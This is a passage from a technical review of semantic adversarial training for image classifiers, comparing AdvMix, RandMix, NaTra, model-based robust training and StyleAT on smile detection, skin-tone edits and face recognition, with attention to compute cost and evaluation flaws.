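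A mask would protect the background and hair in a portrait, but it would protect a smile less because skin surrounds the mouth. Leaving the lips out of the mask would help only partly, since smiling also changes the cheeks and the skin around the eyes.

The wording of the description can cause further unwanted changes. *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that conditional diffusion models mix the defining features of a class with its usual surroundings. When the researchers altered the code of a picture of a tench, a freshwater fish, the angler in the background changed while the fish stayed almost the same. The model had learned to associate the fish with the people who catch it. A request for darker skin could similarly bring in hairstyles, clothes or lighting that often appear in images captioned with those words.

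### Filtering out faulty edits

Yin and colleagues first filter whole pictures with CLIP, a network that converts pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. They subtract the original photograph's list from the edited picture's list, do the same for the two descriptions, and check whether the two differences point in a similar direction. They also check that the edited picture still resembles the original and matches its new description.

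The second filter works on individual pixels and uses a segmentation model trained on real photographs. It drops a pixel from the evaluation if the model's loss there is more than twice, or less than half, the average loss for that class on real photographs. If the average for horses is 0.4, the filter drops horse pixels with a loss above 0.8 or below 0.2. People also select the best pictures by hand.

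A filter of the second kind could remove the most useful examples for training a smile detector. If an existing detector does the filtering and often misses smiles on dark skin, it will have a high loss on many correctly edited dark-skinned faces, and the filter will discard them as faulty. Yin and colleagues recognise that informative edits also raise the loss, and chose the factor of two to avoid filtering too much.

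CLIP has a different weakness, which appears in Yin and colleagues' comparison of street scenes edited to show bad weather or night. By CLIP's measure, 96.5% of the night edits matched the new description better than the old one, but the night edits' Fréchet inception distance was 186.69, worse than the 154.30 of an older GAN-based method. The snow, rain and fog edits had lower distances than those of the earlier methods. Yin and colleagues suspect that diffusion models have difficulty controlling brightness and light, which would also be a concern for skin tone. The evidence is limited, though, because the paper describes the real comparison photographs as taken in normal conditions, which would put any convincing night scene at a disadvantage.

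Errors on edited pictures can come from the model or from the editor, and the two are hard to separate. Yin and colleagues tested 13 segmentation models and measured how well the predicted areas overlapped with the true ones. On one of their two collections, the average score was 84.43 for the original photographs and 83.19 after Gen4Seg recreated them without any edit. Compared with the recreated pictures, colour edits lowered the score by less than three points, to 80.47, while material edits lowered it by 23, to 60.04. Some of that 23-point drop may come from models relying too much on texture, and some from edits that left objects no longer looking like members of their class. Yin and colleagues also report that adding edited pictures to the training data improved performance on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data.

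Anyone training a smile detector on such edits would need to know how often the filter accepts a face whose expression has changed, and could estimate this by checking a random sample of accepted pictures. Even a low rate can be a problem for worst-case training, which tends to select the faulty variants. If 2% of accepted edits alter the smile, and the faults occur independently, about 18% of photographs with ten variants each will have at least one faulty variant.

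## Searching for the worst attribute change during training

In AdvMix, every weight update changes the classifier, so the search for the variant it handles worst has to run again each time a photograph comes up in training. Inversion runs only once for each photograph, before training starts.

### AdvMix's training loop

The code that Gowal and colleagues published takes the latent code z = (z∥, z⊥) of a photograph with label y and proceeds as follows:

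1. Generate dec(z), the reconstruction of the photograph, and record the classifier's loss on it.
2. Draw 512 random numbers, pass them through StyleGAN's mapping network, and take the fine rows of the result as the starting value of z̃⊥.
3. Generate the mixed picture dec(z∥, z̃⊥) and compute its loss for the label y. If the loss is the highest so far, keep the picture.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z̃⊥. Add 0.005 to every number whose increase would raise the loss, and subtract 0.005 from every number whose decrease would raise it.
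5. If a number is now more than 0.03 from its starting value, set it back to that limit.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until z̃⊥ has moved seven times, then check the final picture in the same way.
7. Go back to step 2 with new random numbers, for five starting points in all.

Training then updates the weights using the picture it kept and the original label. Seven moves of 0.005 add up to 0.035, so the limit of 0.030 matters only on the last move. For example, a number that starts at 0.200 and rises every time reaches 0.230 after six moves. The seventh would take it to 0.235, so step 5 sets it back to 0.230.

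The limit applies to the distance from the random starting style, not from the photograph's own style. A new start can therefore change the skin tone and lighting completely, while the gradient steps only adjust the result. Gowal and colleagues do not report how much a move of 0.03 changes a picture.

They searched near random draws to stay with styles that StyleGAN normally produces. The length of a list of 512 random numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares) is nearly always close to √512, or about 22.6, and their formal definition of Z⊥ allows only styles that come from lists of about that length. Searching this set directly would require sending gradients back through the mapping network at every step, which they considered inefficient.

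The algorithm in the paper differs slightly from the code. In the paper, a variant replaces the photograph only if the classifier gets the variant wrong, and the search can stop at the first such variant. The code keeps the picture with the highest cross-entropy loss and always completes all the steps. For example, if a face has a loss of 0.01 and its worst variant has a loss of 0.05, the classifier is still confidently correct on the variant, so the paper's version would train on the original face and the code's version on the variant.

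### What the search costs

In the code, each starting point requires eight forward and seven backward passes through the generator. Including the reconstruction from step 1, one training example requires 41 forward and 35 backward passes. Every generated picture also goes through the classifier.

The natural comparison is Random Mixing with Disentangled Representations, or RandMix, which gives the photograph one random fine style and trains on the result:

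x̃ = dec(z∥, map(r)⊥)

Here r is a list of random numbers and map is the mapping network. RandMix needs one forward pass through the generator and no backward pass. If a backward pass takes about as long as a forward one, AdvMix needs 76 times as much generator computation per example.

### Coloured digits and rare colours

Gowal and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST digits they had coloured. Each digit had its own typical colour in the training set, so colour predicted the label, but the colours in the test set were random. The researchers varied how closely the training colours followed the digits, and each time trained a five-layer network for five epochs (passes through the training set). In every setting, RandMix and AdvMix beat ordinary training, pixel-ball training and mixup, which averages pairs of images and their labels. The differences shrank as colour became less informative.

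They then made some colours rare in the generator's output by training it mostly on zeros, or mostly on zeros and ones. The classifier's accuracy on the test digits was:

| Generator's training data | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
| All digits | 99.11% | 99.19% |
| Mostly zeros and ones | 98.87% | 99.07% |
| Mostly zeros | 97.63% | 98.79% |

With the most skewed generator, AdvMix made about half as many errors as RandMix (1.21% against 2.37%), but both did well. Gowal and colleagues say the gap was small because every colour in this experiment contained some red, green and blue, so training on one colour helped with the others.

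The experiment with pure red, green and blue digits and a linear classifier, described earlier, removed that help. A linear classifier has a separate weight for each pixel in each colour channel. A purely red digit on a black background has zeros in the green and blue channels, so training on it leaves the green and blue weights unchanged. The table sets the accuracies beside the chance of drawing a colour other than red:

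| Generator's training data | Non-red in one draw | Non-red in at least one of five | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced colours | 67% | 99.6% | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 1% | 4.9% | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 0.1% | 0.5% | 53.56% | 85.00% |

(The chances assume that the generator reproduces the colours of its training data in the same proportions.)

MNIST has 60,000 training digits, so five epochs give 300,000 variants. With the 99.9% red generator, about 300 of RandMix's variants would be green or blue, too few to train two-thirds of the weights. If a third of the test digits were red and the classifier got 90% of those right, an overall accuracy of 53.56% would mean it got only about 35% of the green and blue digits right.

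### Restarts or gradient steps?

RandMix draws one starting style, while AdvMix draws five and then improves each by gradient steps. Gowal and colleagues report no run with only one of these two changes.

The reported figures suggest that the extra draws were not enough by themselves. With the 99.9% red generator, at most 0.5% of AdvMix's examples had a non-red starting style. RandMix had twice that share with the 99% red generator and still scored lower, at 83.18% against 85.00%. AdvMix's accuracy also barely changed as the chance of a non-red start fell from 99.6% to 0.5%. The most likely explanation is that the gradient steps changed the colour of digits that started out red. The digits wouldn't need to become pure green, because even a trace of green trains the green weights. This is an inference from six numbers, though, and a run with five draws and no gradient steps would have been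 a simple way to test it.

Without gradients, it takes many random draws to find rare colours. If one style in 1,000 is non-red, it takes 693 draws to have a 50% chance of finding one, and about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. Using all 76 of AdvMix's passes for random draws would find a non-red style for about 7% of the digits.

RandMix's win with balanced colours, by 88.55% to 85.07%, needs a different explanation. Worst-case training should not have to give up average accuracy for robustness in this experiment. By symmetry, a classifier with the same weights in all three channels can achieve the lowest average loss. It gives the same output for a digit in any of the three colours, so its worst-case loss equals its average loss. Since the worst-case loss can never be lower than the average, this classifier also achieves the lowest possible worst-case loss.

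So the gap must come from how training went, or from pictures the search reached outside the three pure colours. The instability that Gowal and colleagues blamed is a plausible cause. If the classifier is worst on green, the search supplies mostly green digits until another colour becomes the worst, and the weights may not settle within five epochs. RandMix, by contrast, supplies all three colours evenly throughout training.

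### Three ways to search a learned change

Robey and colleagues did test random draws and gradient steps separately, using generators G(x, δ) that had learned changes such as snow or brightness. They wrote three training algorithms, each with a setting k:

- Model-based Data Augmentation (MDA) draws k random values of δ and trains on all k variants.
- Model-based Robust Training (MRT) draws k random values and trains on the hardest.
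- Model-based Adversarial Training (MAT) starts at δ = 0, takes k gradient steps that raise the loss, and trains on the result.

They tested the resulting classifiers on real or simulated pictures of the change, without searching for the worst case:

| Pictures and change | Ordinary training | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, brighter | 30.5% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| House numbers, higher contrast | 55.9% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 55.2% |
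| German traffic signs, brighter | 40.3% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| German traffic signs, higher contrast | 44.5% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 55.1% |
| Street signs, snow | 52.0% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Street signs, haze | 57.2% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| Street signs, rain | 62.6% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

MAT did best in three of the seven rows, but by a large margin only for brighter traffic signs. In three others it fell at least 13 points behind both sampling methods, and on high-contrast house numbers it did no better than ordinary training. When Robey and colleagues applied generators to datasets the generators had not been trained on, MAT did best in two of nine comparisons and tied in another. They note that these results are the opposite of what researchers had found for small pixel changes, where gradient methods work best.

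MDA and MRT never differ by more than 2.5 points in the table, and the way MRT chooses its variants may be the reason. The printed algorithm draws one δ for each picture in a minibatch (the group of examples used for one weight update), adds up the losses, and repeats this k times. It then keeps the whole set of variants with the highest total, rather than the hardest variant of each picture. High and low losses largely cancel in the total. If the losses are independent and roughly normally distributed, the hardest of ten variants of a single picture has a loss about 1.5 standard deviations above average. In the highest-loss set of ten, with 64 pictures per set, the average loss per picture is only about 0.2 standard deviations higher than usual. MRT would then be close to plain random augmentation, and its results are weak evidence of how a true best-of-k search would perform.

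Robey and colleagues also varied k on brighter house numbers, where all the scores were higher than in the table. MRT rose from 81.2% at k = 1 to 83.2% at k = 20, while MDA fell from 81.7% at k = 1 to 79.7% at k = 50. The half-point difference at k = 1 is due to chance, because both algorithms then train on one random variant and are identical. MAT scored 81.9% with one gradient step and between 75.6% and 79.9% with more. Robey and colleagues suggest that longer searches find more challenging changes. These may be harder than anything in the test pictures, so training on them would not raise the score.

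### When sampling is enough

Whether sampling can replace gradients depends largely on how many numbers the search varies. Suppose an edit moves a face along a single attribute direction, z + t·a, with t running from −1 for the lightest skin to 1 for the darkest. Trying 21 evenly spaced values of t takes 21 forward passes and no gradients, and every t in the range is within 0.05 of a tested value. If the loss never changes by more than 2 per unit of t, the true maximum is at most 0.1 above the highest loss found.

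A gradient search can do worse than trying evenly spaced values on the same line. Suppose the loss is 0.2 at t = 0 and rises towards lighter skin, peaking at 0.5 when t = −0.3. In the other direction, it first dips, then climbs to 3 at t = 0.9. Gradient steps from t = 0 lead to the small peak and stay there, while the evenly spaced search finds the loss of 3 because its values include 0.9.

Covering the range soon becomes impractical as dimensions are added. A grid with 21 values in each dimension has 441 points in two dimensions and about 38 billion in eight. Random draws have the same problem. If the classifier fails on a tenth of a one-dimensional range, ten draws will find a failure 65% of the time. But if it fails only when each of eight numbers falls in a particular tenth of its range, only one draw in 100 million will find a failure on average. AdvMix's fine rows contain 5,120 numbers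 in the published code, so gradients are much more useful there, unless many different styles cause the error.

This fits MAT's poor results on house numbers and its better results on some of the traffic signs, since Robey and colleagues used two-number codes for small digit pictures and eight-number codes for larger pictures. It does not fit MAT's 55.1% on high-contrast traffic signs. Robey and colleagues advise sampling when a change takes many different forms and using gradients when there is a single difficult one. Sampling also works with generators that have no usable gradient.

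### Hard examples at the same cost

A fair test would use the same amount of computation for random draws, best-of-k sampling and gradient search. Neither AdvMix's comparison with RandMix nor the comparison of MDA, MRT and MAT does this. Recent work has come closer to showing how the three approaches compare, but has not settled the question for attribute changes.

In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) generate new training images that are hard for the current classifier. This worked better than training on ordinary synthetic data and took far fewer images and training iterations. The method creates new images instead of editing an attribute of existing ones, but the results support the idea that choosing hard examples can save computation overall.

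Another way to reduce computation is to search only where it is likely to help. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model to make extra versions of only the 30–40% of training images that a classifier had not learned early on. This consistently beat making extra versions of every image, and improved accuracy by up to 2.8%. In AdvMix, running the search on only 35% of the photographs would cut the number of searches by about two-thirds. However, the extra images kept the semantic features of the originals, so the result may not carry over to changes of skin tone. A classifier that easily learns to recognize a smile in the original photograph may still miss it on darker skin.

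The only comparison with a matched budget was made at test time, not during training. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) averages a classifier's predictions over generated views of a radar image, and compares this with averaging over copies with random pixel noise. With the same number of classifier evaluations, the generated views gave better results. But this budget excludes the computation needed to generate the views, and generation accounts for much of AdvMix's computation. According to *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026), slow generation and poor image quality have long limited the use of such edited images as training data.

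### Searching over attributes without seeking errors

*Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* (Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, AAAI 2021) used a method that needed less computation and added a safeguard against changing the label. The classifier had to name the colour of a single object in a computer-drawn picture, whatever the object's shape, size, material or position. AttGAN, a network built to edit named attributes of faces, changed the objects' attributes.

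They describe their goal as a min-max problem, but the search itself doesn't look for the highest classification loss. It adjusts the attributes α to reduce

loss(y) + loss(ŷ) − β (λ₁‖h − h′‖² + λ₂‖α − α′‖²)

The two losses measure how far the classifier's output for the edited picture is from the true label y and from its prediction ŷ for the original. The vectors h and h′ are the classifier's internal features for the original and edited pictures, and α and α′ are the pictures' attributes. The aim of the search is therefore an edited picture that the classifier still labels correctly but whose features and attributes differ as much as possible from the original's. The weight β sets how much this difference counts in the search.

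After a few epochs of ordinary training, the method adds edited pictures every second epoch, as many as 30% of the training set. Each edited picture takes 15 search steps, which comes to about 22 steps per training picture over 15 epochs. AdvMix takes 35 steps per picture in every epoch, or 175 over the five epochs of the digit experiment.

The test objects had combinations of attributes absent from training. For new combinations of material and position, training with the search raised accuracy to 69.49%, from 59.90% with ordinary training, while the better of two pixel-based methods reached 65.50%. For size and position, accuracy rose from 89.92% to 95.22%. The experiments did not compare the search with random attribute edits, so it may have added little to what AttGAN's varied pictures would have achieved without it.

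Gokhale and colleagues tested the ŷ term separately, on digits that they rotated, shifted and rescaled. With extra pictures equal to 30% of the training set, adding the term raised accuracy from 37.80% to 41.43%. With 10%, accuracy rose more, from 23.57% to 36.84%.

For a biased smile detector, however, this safeguard has the same drawback as filtering edits by their loss. It steers the search away from the smiling dark-skinned faces that the detector gets wrong, whereas AdvMix would select them.

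### When the highest loss comes from a faulty picture

AdvMix has no such safeguard, so its search tends to select the faulty variants described earlier, in which the smile is lost. Suppose four variants of a smiling face keep the smile and have losses between 0.1 and 0.4. A fifth has lost the smile, and the classifier correctly gives "smiling" a probability of 5%. This variant's loss for the original label is 3.0, so the search selects it, and training pushes the classifier towards labelling an unsmiling face as smiling. The search favours such faults more strongly as the classifier gets better at recognising expressions. If the classifier lowers the probability to 1%, for example, the loss rises to 4.6.

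Gradient steps may add further faults by moving a weak smile towards no smile. Anyone checking for faults should therefore look at the pictures the search selected, and look again late in training.

Gokhale and colleagues saw this kind of fault when they set β too high. AttGAN had trained only on pictures of single objects, but it began producing pictures of several objects in different colours, so no single colour label was correct. Pixel attacks have a similar problem. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which accuracy under attack levelled off near 90% on CIFAR-10, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people.

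A search can also fool a classifier without changing anything meaningful in the picture. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) examines methods that edit a picture until a classifier changes its answer. On faces, one of these methods, SCE, added masks and textures that fooled several classifiers at once, including one meant to serve as an independent check. Most of the paper's quality measures did not detect the problem, but one did by testing whether training on the edited pictures made a classifier more accurate. By that measure, SCE scored 23.4 on a hair-colour task, while DiDAE, a method designed to change one attribute at a time, scored 35.5. SCE's edits are sometimes useful, however, as it scored 90.6 against DiDAE's 77.0 on a dataset called Square.

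Limiting the search is the simplest remedy. AdvMix's limit of 0.03 keeps each style near one that the generator normally produces, which should reduce strange textures. But it doesn't help when the random starting style already changes the mouth. Even a good latent space may need further limits. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent code of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and keeps the results clean by penalising large pixel changes and regularly smoothing the code. A pixel limit like this would also rule out most changes of skin tone.

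Another option is to reject pictures that have changed too much, or to weaken the change. AdA, the method in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021), searches for damaging corruptions by altering the weights of a network that turns one image into another. It then compares the result with the original using structural similarity, an index based on local brightness, contrast and pattern, and reduces the alteration if the similarity is too low. This catches pictures that have become unrecognisable, but it is less suited to catching a changed smile, because the index is averaged over the whole picture and changes little when only the mouth does.

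Robey and colleagues include the unedited picture in every weight update:

loss(G(x, δ), y) + λ · loss(x, y)

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value reduces the effect of faulty variants. Suppose there are 1,000 smiling and 1,000 straight faces, and the search removes the smile from 200 of the smiling ones. Without the second term, the classifier trains on 1,200 straight-looking faces, of which 16.7% have the label "smiling". With λ = 1, the 1,000 original straight faces count as well, and the share falls to 9.1%. But the second term also gives more weight to any link between skin tone and smiling in the original photographs, so raising λ partly works against the purpose of the edits.

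## What worst-case training achieved on face images

On CelebA, worst-case training made the smile detector more accurate on ordinary photographs and much harder to mislead with edits. Gowal and colleagues trained a small five-layer network in several ways, for 20 epochs each time, on pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They then measured clean accuracy on the unaltered test photographs and accuracy under perturbation. For the second measure they ran AdvMix's own search on every test photograph, with ten random starting styles where training uses five. A photograph counted as an error if the search found even one variant that the network got wrong. The table gives the results for smiling and for the hardest of the four attributes they tried:

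| Training | Smiling, clean | Smiling, under perturbation | Hardest attribute, clean | Hardest attribute, under perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.22% | 18.60% | 78.05% | 0.23% |
| mixup | 90.95% | 30.49% | 76.80% | 0.03% |
| Pixel ball of 4/255 | 91.11% | 60.93% | 76.61% | 9.74% |
| Pixel ball of 8/255 | 89.29% | 56.19% | 74.39% | 5.68% |
| RandMix | 90.36% | 23.51% | 76.41% | 0.42% |
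| AdvMix | 92.29% | 74.55% | 79.47% | 47.95% |

AdvMix lowered the smile detector's clean error from 9.78% to 7.71%, the 21% reduction cited in the paper's abstract. The detector classified about two more photographs correctly in every hundred. Clean accuracy on the other three attributes rose by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

AdvMix made a far larger difference under perturbation. The search could flip the ordinary detector's answer on about four in five of the photographs it had classified correctly, but only about one in five after AdvMix. Jalal and colleagues had earlier trained a gender classifier against pairs of nearly identical generated faces. After training, it also still gave different answers for the two faces in 22% of the pairs that their attack produced.

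Accuracy under perturbation on the hardest attribute rose from 0.23% to 47.95%, but is still poor. CelebA's attributes are yes-or-no labels, so a classifier that ignored the image and always gave the more common answer would be right at least half the time, and no edit could change its answer. Accuracy under perturbation therefore means little unless the clean accuracy is reported too.

Even the clean accuracy is hard to judge for this attribute, because Gowal and colleagues withheld the names of all the attributes except smiling, citing their "sensitive connotation". Without the name, readers cannot look up how common the attribute is, so they cannot tell whether 79.47% is far above or only slightly above the score from always giving the same answer. They also cannot check whether the fine style is irrelevant to the label. If the attribute were heavy make-up or hair colour, for example,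 the fine style would be relevant, and swapping it would make the labels wrong.

### A test that resembles the training

The perturbation test uses the same generator and the same kind of search as AdvMix's training. Of the other methods in the table, only RandMix trained on StyleGAN's images. AdvMix's 74.55% shows that its training carried over to new photographs. The test does not show whether the detector would also withstand a change of skin tone produced by another generator or by different lighting. The clean accuracy does not have this weakness, since it was measured on unaltered photographs.

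Also, no one reported checking whether the test variants kept their smiles. Since the search favours faulty variants, some of the 25.45% counted as errors may be pictures that had lost the smile and that the detector correctly labelled "not smiling". Lost smiles could also raise the score, because AdvMix may have learned during training to label such pictures "smiling".

The paper reports one number per method, with no spread across repeated training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. It also doesn't break down accuracy by skin tone, so the two-point gain in clean accuracy could have come entirely from light-skinned faces.

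### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Training on a pixel ball usually lowers clean accuracy. At 8/255, it did so on all four attributes, by between 0.9 and 4.1 points. Gowal and colleagues call this trade-off consistent, but at 4/255 their smile detector's clean accuracy rose from 90.22% to 91.11%. Because AdvMix improved both clean accuracy and robustness on every attribute, they concluded that accuracy is "not necessarily at odds with robustness" when the changes are semantic.

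The claim is modest enough that one good example supports it. It also agrees with AdvMix's premise, under which an ideal classifier loses nothing by ignoring the fine style. The conflict would return, however, if the labels were biased by skin tone.

The premise explains why accuracy need not fall, but not why it rose. Gowal and colleagues suggest that CelebA's training and test photographs differ slightly in fine style, so a detector that relied on the training set's style would do worse on the test set, but they did not measure this difference. A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that a small network benefits from almost any kind of harder training picture. Mixup, blanking out patches (Cutout) and pasting in patches from other photographs (CutMix) each improved clean smile accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, though none is designed to vary skin tone. A larger network might gain less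 from AdvMix, but this would need testing.

In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) also report gains in accuracy and robustness, using larger networks and face pictures of 1024 by 1024 pixels. They criticise AdvMix for its low resolution and for the computation needed to invert a whole dataset. Their method avoids inversion by generating new pictures. It changes coarse and fine styles, as well as the random noise that StyleGAN uses for small details. Half of the training pictures stay unaltered.

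Poursaeed and colleagues argue that AdvMix did not need to keep the coarse styles fixed, because changing them does not alter a label such as gender. That argument doesn't apply to smiles, since the coarser layers shape the mouth. They also say that their classifiers became more robust to attacks absent from training, including recolouring, spatial distortion and small pixel changes. But the training did include something close to a small pixel change, because their noise edits are barely noticeable.

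### NaTra's gains over random edits

NaTra (short for "natural transformation") is the method of Wang and colleagues, whose faster inversion and unlabelled attribute directions came up earlier. It also gives every photograph its own limit on the size of the edit. Training raises the limit until the classifier makes a mistake or the limit reaches a cap, so faces that the classifier already finds difficult receive milder edits. On CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 high-resolution portraits, the clean accuracies were:

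| Task | Ordinary training | Pixel ball | Random changes to the code | NaTra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 84.16% | 84.28% | 86.12% | 86.33% |
| Eyeglasses | 96.82% | 95.86% | 97.12% | 98.11% |
| Gender | 90.32% | 91.41% | 91.56% | 93.10% |
| Age | 79.76% | 79.81% | 81.79% | 80.18% |
| Identity | 75.87% | 75.69% | 76.16% | 77.02% |

For smiling, random changes to the latent code achieved almost all of NaTra's improvement, 1.96 points out of 2.17. For age, random changes did better than NaTra. NaTra's search was more useful for eyeglasses, gender and identity, where it beat random changes by about one to one and a half points.

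Wang and colleagues present these figures as an evaluation of robustness but report no accuracy under perturbation. NaTra is therefore further evidence that edited faces can improve ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't show how often an edit could still mislead the classifier.

The paper's comparisons are also unreliable. It reports an improvement of about 8% over pixel training, but the largest gap in its tables is 2.25 points. It lists AdvMix as a comparison method but has no row for it. The row for a reduced version of NaTra contains AdvMix's four published accuracies, identical to two decimal places, even though the two papers used different photographs and networks. AdvMix's 92.29% for smiling appears there as a result for gender. A labelling mistake might explain this, but the paper still provides no usable comparison between NaTra and AdvMix.

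### StyleAT and face recognition

A more demanding test appeared in 2026, for systems that recognise people instead of smiles. Such a system converts each photograph into a list of numbers and accepts two photographs as the same person if their lists are similar enough. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, set the threshold so that 1% of unaltered pairs showing different people would pass. They then built an attack, BoundStyle, that edits one photograph so the system no longer matches it to another of the same person. Leaving out the cropping of the picture, the attack looks for

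min over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ β of sim(F(G(l + δ)), F(x′))

Here l is the latent code of the photograph, G is the generator StyleGAN3, F is the network that produces the list of numbers, x′ is the other photograph, and sim is the similarity. β limits how far the edit can move the code.

Unlike AdvMix, BoundStyle can change any part of the code, so only the limit on the size of the edit keeps the person recognisable.

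StyleAT, the defence, takes an existing recognition network and trains it further on 52,269 pairs of photographs. It uses three versions of each photograph: the original, a BoundStyle edit with β = 3, and the same edit with an added pixel change of up to 24/255. For every version, the network tries to reduce

loss = max(0, sim(a, n) − sim(a, p) + μ)

where a is the photograph, p shows the same person, n is the most similar photograph of somebody else in the batch, and μ is a margin. Suppose a has a similarity of 0.5 to p and 0.4 to n, and the margin is 0.2. The loss is then 0.1, and it reaches zero once the gap between the two similarities has grown from 0.1 to 0.2.

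To make this practical, Shapira and colleagues cut the search to three steps during training but used 30 for testing. Inverting the training photographs and fine-tuning the generator still took about nine GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor working for a day). Each training run then took four days on eight GPUs, and finding good settings took several runs. The inversion and fine-tuning are done only once, but every new network needs its own training.

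They tested the result on two collections that neither network had trained on, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and VGG-Face. They also asked 181 volunteers whether pairs of photographs from the two collections showed the same person. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that a standard network, ResNet, and the volunteers recognised:

| Faces | Who or what judged them | Unaltered | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
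|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | ResNet, ordinary | 99.1% | 93.5% | 83.8% | 70.8% | 39.5% |
| LFW | ResNet with StyleAT | 99.5% | 97.7% | 91.7% | 84.3% | 50.7% |
| VGG-Face | ResNet, ordinary | 100.0% | 84.0% | 72.4% | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| VGG-Face | ResNet with StyleAT | 100.0% | 88.5% | 81.4% | 65.4% | 35.3% |
| Both | Volunteers | about 85% | 64.8% | 57.3% | 48.2% | 33.2% |

StyleAT improved robustness without lowering accuracy on unaltered faces. At the largest edits, however, the gain was 11.2 points on LFW and only 0.7 on VGG-Face. The test used 216 pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face, so the 0.7 points amount to a single pair. A second network, RepVGG, also gained more on LFW (from 40.5% to 54.3%) than on VGG-Face (from 32.0% to 35.7%).

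The 95% confidence intervals for StyleAT and the ordinary networks do not overlap on LFW at β = 1.5 and above, but they overlap at every edit size on VGG-Face. These intervals reflect variation from the choice of test pairs, but not from retraining the network.

At β = 3, the volunteers recognised only a third of the people, so the edit often seems to have removed what people use to identify a face. StyleAT trains the network to treat faces before and after edits of this size as the same person. This could make the network accept strangers as matches, a form of the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found in digit classifiers. The 1% threshold limits such errors on unaltered photographs, but Shapira and colleagues did not test edits designed to make one person pass for another.

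They describe the largest edits as stress tests rather than realistic conditions. Results on the smaller edits are better evidence for the method, since people still recognised more than half of the faces at β = 1.5. At that setting, StyleAT improved ResNet by 7.9 points on LFW and 9.0 on VGG-Face, though the VGG-Face result is less certain.

### Pixel training against large edits

Shapira and colleagues also tested StyleAT against DiffPrivate, an attack that edits faces with a diffusion model and played no part in the training. This avoids the main weakness of AdvMix's test. They trained one version of StyleAT without the added pixel changes, which makes it possible to see where the improvement came from. These are the results for ResNet on LFW, where DiffPrivate's edits have their own scale:

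| Attack | Ordinary network | StyleAT without pixel changes | Full StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, β = 2 | 70.8% | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| BoundStyle, β = 3 | 39.5% | 51.9% | 50.7% |
| DiffPrivate, size 4 | 71.8% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| DiffPrivate, size 6 | 33.8% | 38.0% | 47.2% |

Adding pixel changes shifted results against BoundStyle by only about one point in either direction. But against DiffPrivate's largest edits, they accounted for 9.2 of the 13.4 points gained. On VGG-Face, full StyleAT gained only 0.7 points against edits of that size.

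This seems to be because DiffPrivate adds faint noise to the picture along with the visible edit. JPEG compression and similar filters, which remove fine noise, weakened DiffPrivate considerably but had little effect on BoundStyle. A frequency analysis supports this explanation, showing that BoundStyle's changes are mostly broad and smooth, whereas DiffPrivate's include more fine detail. Much of StyleAT's success against the unfamiliar attack may therefore come from resistance to noise, and a smaller part from its training on visible edits.

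Measured accuracy also depends on which model the attack targets. The StyleAT version of RepVGG recognised 88.9% of the LFW pairs when DiffPrivate's largest edits were aimed at the ordinary RepVGG, but 50.0% when they were aimed at the StyleAT version itself. Testing a defence on adversarial pictures made to attack the ordinary model can make it look much stronger than it is.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that pixel training does not protect against large semantic edits. Their evidence is indirect, because they never trained a network on pixel changes alone and instead used DOA, a defence that trains on faces with adversarial patches. DOA raised ResNet's accuracy against DiffPrivate at size 5 from 41.7% to 54.6%, but lowered it against BoundStyle at β = 3 from 39.5% to 35.4%. Training on patches, which change a small area by a large amount, could have different effects from training on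 small changes across the whole image.

In AdvMix's experiments, pixel training with a bound of 4/255 raised the smile detector's accuracy under perturbation from 18.60% to 60.93%, about three-quarters of AdvMix's gain. On the other three attributes, training with the better of the two pixel bounds achieved about 20%, 90% and 20% of AdvMix's gain.

The kind of edit may be part of the explanation. AdvMix's edits mostly change colour and texture, and a pixel ball includes small changes to both. BoundStyle can also change the shape of the face or turn the head, which moves edges across the picture and changes many pixels by large amounts.

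AdvMix's search may also have found subtle patterns that cause the detector to make errors, much as DiffPrivate does. The RandMix result is some evidence for this. RandMix trains on random styles with widely varying colours and lighting, yet it reached only 23.51% on smiling under perturbation. If ordinary colour changes had caused most of the failures, RandMix should have helped more.

Qiu et al. (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, found something similar when they attacked face recognition through named attributes. Edits based on pale skin succeeded more often than edits based on an open mouth. But the edits succeeded only after further optimisation against the network, so a successful "pale skin" attack is weak evidence that pale skin alone causes a network to make errors.

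The same filters could help explain why AdvMix's variants are misclassified. If JPEG compression or a slight blur corrected most of these errors, fine patterns would be the likely cause. If the errors remained, broader changes such as skin tone or lighting would be more likely.

Like AdvMix's style swaps, BoundStyle does not isolate skin tone. The main patterns Shapira and colleagues found in its edits were ageing, a change of lighting combined with a different nose, a younger appearance with smoother skin, a turn of the head, and a change in face width. To measure the effect of skin tone, they would have to restrict δ to a single skin-tone direction and check that the edited faces kept their other features.

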